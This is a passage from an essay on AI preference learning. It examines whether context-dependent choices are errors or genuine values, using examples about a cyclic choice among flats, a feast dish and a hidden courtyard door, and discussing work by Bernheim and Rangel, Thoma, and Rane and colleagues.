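Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned this critique. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, recount his example of Joe, who is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do. On this view, we can say that Joe would rather have the fruit, without imagining a perfectly rational Joe inside the real one.

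In Infante and colleagues' version of the story, Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman can call the cake a mistake only by assuming that Joe judges correctly at the mirror and incorrectly in the cafeteria.

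Their reply shows that regret in one context is weak evidence of a mistake, but it is less effective against regret that a person feels in every context. If Joe wished he could stop even while reaching for the cake, Hausman's interpretation would be much more convincing.

A defender of purification could also stop looking for preferences already present in the person and ask which ones the person ought to have. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, finds this version more plausible but argues that it still fails. Her example is someone who compares three flats by size, commute and closeness to nature:

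| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

The person prefers flat D to flat C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. They prefer E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. These preferences form a cycle, which standard theories of rational choice forbid. Reversing any one of them breaks the cycle, but the best flat then depends on which one is reversed. It is C if they reverse the first preference, D if they reverse the second, and E if they reverse the third.

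Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that people ought to have consistent preferences. But she argues that this requirement and the person's existing desires may leave open which consistent preferences to adopt. Until the person decides, there may be no fact about which flat is best by their own standards. A learner that fitted one reward function to these choices would still produce a ranking or a tie, and developers could easily mistake that result for a fact about what the person values.

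Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for corrected preferences. An economist can simplify inconsistent data to fit a model, much as a model of unemployment might assign one home address to someone who has two. The simplification may be useful as long as nobody claims the second home was an error. A developer could treat a learned reward the same way, but would then have no grounds for overruling a person whose choices did not fit it.

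### Leaving options unranked

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. This must hold in every situation that the analyst accepts as a guide to the person's welfare. Where choices conflict, the method leaves the options unranked.

The analyst first has to separate the options from the conditions in which the person chooses. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else chooses for the person. Any feature that would stay the same, such as a car's colour, belongs to the option, and the rest, such as the time at which the person decides, are conditions of choosing. By this test, lamb with the family and lamb alone at home are different options because the company is part of the meal, so Nadia's habits don't conflict.

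A conflict would arise if her wishes about one particular meal depended on where she was when the assistant asked. Suppose it asks about the next feast on three occasions, offering lamb, lentils or plain bread. On each occasion, she answers according to one of these rankings, whichever dishes are on offer:

| Where the assistant asks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Lentils | Bread | Lamb |
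| At her grandmother's table | Lamb | Lentils | Bread |
| At work | Lentils | Lamb | Bread |

She never chooses bread when she could have lentils, so lentils rank above bread. She chooses lamb over lentils at her grandmother's table and lentils over lamb elsewhere, so those two are unranked. Lamb and bread are also unranked, because she prefers bread at home. With this method, the assistant can rule out bread when lentils are available, but it has no way to choose between lentils and lamb.

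Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of Americans in Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Suppose Nadia had misheard her grandmother and thought the lentils contained bacon. The analyst could then discard her choice on that occasion. Lentils come first in both remaining rows, so they would count as better than lamb as well as bread. Lamb and bread would remain unranked.

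This deals well with ignorance but less well with weakness. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a misunderstanding of what is on offer, and Nadia may understand what is on offer when she gives in to the smell of lamb. They extend the idea to addiction, citing evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user sees things associated with the drug. An analyst would need comparable evidence about roast lamb before discarding what Nadia says at the table.

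The method never rejects a choice that the analyst has accepted as a guide, and its rankings are never circular. But each extra context can only remove rankings or leave them as they are. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if the analyst included every conceivable situation, choices might become almost useless as a guide. They also prove that when choices depart only slightly from the standard theory, the method gives nearly the standard results, so it is most informative when context has little effect on choices.

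An ordinary reward function gives every option a number, so it cannot leave two options unranked. If it gave lamb and lentils equal scores, adding a free dessert to the lamb would make it the better option, but Nadia might still choose the lentils at home and the lamb at her grandmother's, with or without dessert. To use Bernheim and Rangel's method, a developer would have to record that her choices conflict and decide what the system should do in such cases, for instance ask or wait.

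### Values learned for a purpose

Two findings from psychology don't fit well with treating a context effect as either a mistake or part of what a person wants. The first concerns how people learn what things are worth. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one canteen serves soup worth 2 and curry worth 4, while another serves pasta worth 6 and fish worth 8. Someone who always chooses within one canteen needs to remember only that curry is the better dish in the first and pasta the worse dish in the second. But if a third canteen offers curry and pasta together, someone relying on that memory would choose the curry, even though the pasta is worth more.

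Juechems, Altun and colleagues (2022), in *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands*, tested whether the comparisons people expect to make affect how they learn values. In two experiments, participants learned the values of items within separate contexts. One group expected to compare items across those contexts later, and the other expected to choose only within them. Both groups had identical learning experiences, but the first group learned values closer to a single absolute scale. Juechems and colleagues conclude that people rationally adapt how they represent value to the task.

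Someone who takes the curry over the pasta has made a worse choice, but they learned in a way that was sensible for the choices they expected. They would not defend the preference as one of their values. The mistake is perhaps closest to missing knowledge, since they did not know which comparisons were coming. The experiments used values that participants learned during the study, so they are weak evidence about commitments such as family loyalty. They are more relevant to annotation. If the result carries over, developers who want annotators to judge jokes and medical advice on one scale should tell them so before they start.

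The second finding concerns how people simplify a task before planning. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she treats all buildings as obstacles, she will go to the restaurant, and a learner that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

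Their remedy is to infer two things together, the reward R and the simplified picture of the task C that the person used for planning:

P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) × P(R, C)

∝ means "is proportional to", and P(R, C) is the probability the learner assigned to each combination before it saw the path. Suppose Alice visits three towns. She goes to the bakery in the first, where it opens onto the street, and to the restaurant in the other two, where the bakery is behind an unlocked building. Assume she follows her preference 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places. If the learner assumes she knows about the doors, the probability of her choices is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.002, if she prefers the bakery, and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045, if she prefers the restaurant. Starting from even odds, the learner puts the chance that she prefers the bakery at 5%.

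The learner can also consider that she may not have noticed the doors. In that case, she would go to the restaurant in the second and third towns whatever she preferred. Her choices across the towns would then have probability 0.95 if she prefers the bakery and 0.05 if she prefers the restaurant. If all four combinations of preference and noticing were equally likely at the start, the chance that she prefers the bakery is now 91%.

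Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated people moving through three grids, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with passages through some of their squares. Each person preferred either pink or yellow, and either knew about the passages or treated every block as solid. One learner inferred only the person's reward, and the other also inferred whether the person knew about the passages. The two learners did about equally well when the person knew about them. The hardest case was a person who preferred pink but treated the blocks as solid, and so reached the pink goal in only one of the three grids. The reward-only learner assigned a high probability to this person preferring yellow, while the other learner correctly inferred pink.

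The researchers also showed replays of the paths to 100 human participants. In the hardest case, 70% correctly identified the person's preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, participants' judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint learner and 0.76 with those of the reward-only learner, though four cases are very few for comparing correlations. The researchers had also told participants that people might overlook the passages, so the study does not show that participants would have thought of this themselves. The joint learner had a similar advantage, because the researchers had programmed in the relevant simplification. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more features that a person might ignore.

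Overlooking a door can be a reasonable way to save effort, but Alice still wants to know about it so that she can go to the bakery. Nadia's choices might also depend on how she simplifies them. At home she may think of buying meat as a question about animals, and at the feast she may think of the lamb as something her grandmother made. A joint learner might work out which description she was using in each place. But nothing shows either description to be wrong, as the map does for Alice's, because both are true and each leaves out something Nadia cares about.

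### Checking with the person

The assistant can talk to Nadia as well as watch her, so the simplest check is to give her the relevant facts and see whether her choice changes. If she stops eating lamb when she learns that her grandmother wouldn't mind, she was missing knowledge. The same check would work for Alice's door and the energy prices, but not for SuperReasoner's choice, because he already has all the facts. Giving information can also change what a person pays attention to. Kahneman's work suggests that people give too much weight to whatever part of life they are thinking about. Reading Nadia a description of a slaughterhouse at the table would inform her and also make the animals temporarily more important to her. If she then stopped eating, the assistant could not tell which effect was responsible.

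Giving her more time would help if she was rushed or had just taken the plate in front of her. But waiting also takes her out of the context. By the next morning she is no longer hungry or sitting with her family, so waiting tends to favour whatever she wants at home. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same problem with choices that people reverse as the moment approaches. The choices alone cannot settle the disagreement between those who would trust the earlier one because it is free of temptation and those who would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close.

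The assistant could instead point out to her that she eats lamb at feasts but avoids meat at home. Leonard Savage, who developed an influential theory of rational choice, once made a similar comparison between two of his own preferences. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. His theory did not allow both preferences.

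Savage rewrote the two problems as lotteries with 100 tickets. In each problem, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so he could ignore them. On the other 11, he faced the same choice both times, between $500,000 on every ticket and $2.5 million on ten of them. He preferred the $500,000, changed his second answer to match, and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with how Savage settled the conflict, but they point out that he did it by consulting a third version of the problem, in which he felt more confident. They see no reason to think this gave the uniquely correct answer. Savage also already believed that his preferences ought to be consistent. Nadia may see her two habits side by side and be content with both. That would be some evidence that the lamb reflects a value, though she might just be defending a habit.

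Finally, the assistant could ask which choice she endorses. This seems the most respectful check, and it can work well for weakness. If she says both at home and at the feast that she would rather not eat meat, the assistant has a good reason to help her avoid it. If in both places she approves of eating lamb at feasts and lentils at home, it has a good reason to leave her habits alone. If it asks her in only one place, her answer is much less informative. Infante and colleagues consider asking Joe which context best represents his true self, but object that his idea of his true self may also depend on the context. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar point about asking people to choose between their choices. That further choice is also made in some context, so it needs the same scrutiny, and so does any later choice used to check it.

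There may be no neutral way to ask someone what they prefer. Experiments have found that, for some pairs of options, people choose one when offered both but name a higher price for the other when they value them separately. The objection about Joe's true self, by contrast, is only an argument. It doesn't show how often real people endorse different choices in different places, and many may endorse the same choice everywhere.

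The case is difficult if Nadia sincerely endorses the lentils at home and just as sincerely endorses the lamb at her grandmother's table. The assistant could then determine the result by choosing where to ask her. It could tell the cousin to prepare both dishes and let Nadia decide at the meal, but she would then be at her grandmother's table, where she chooses the lamb.
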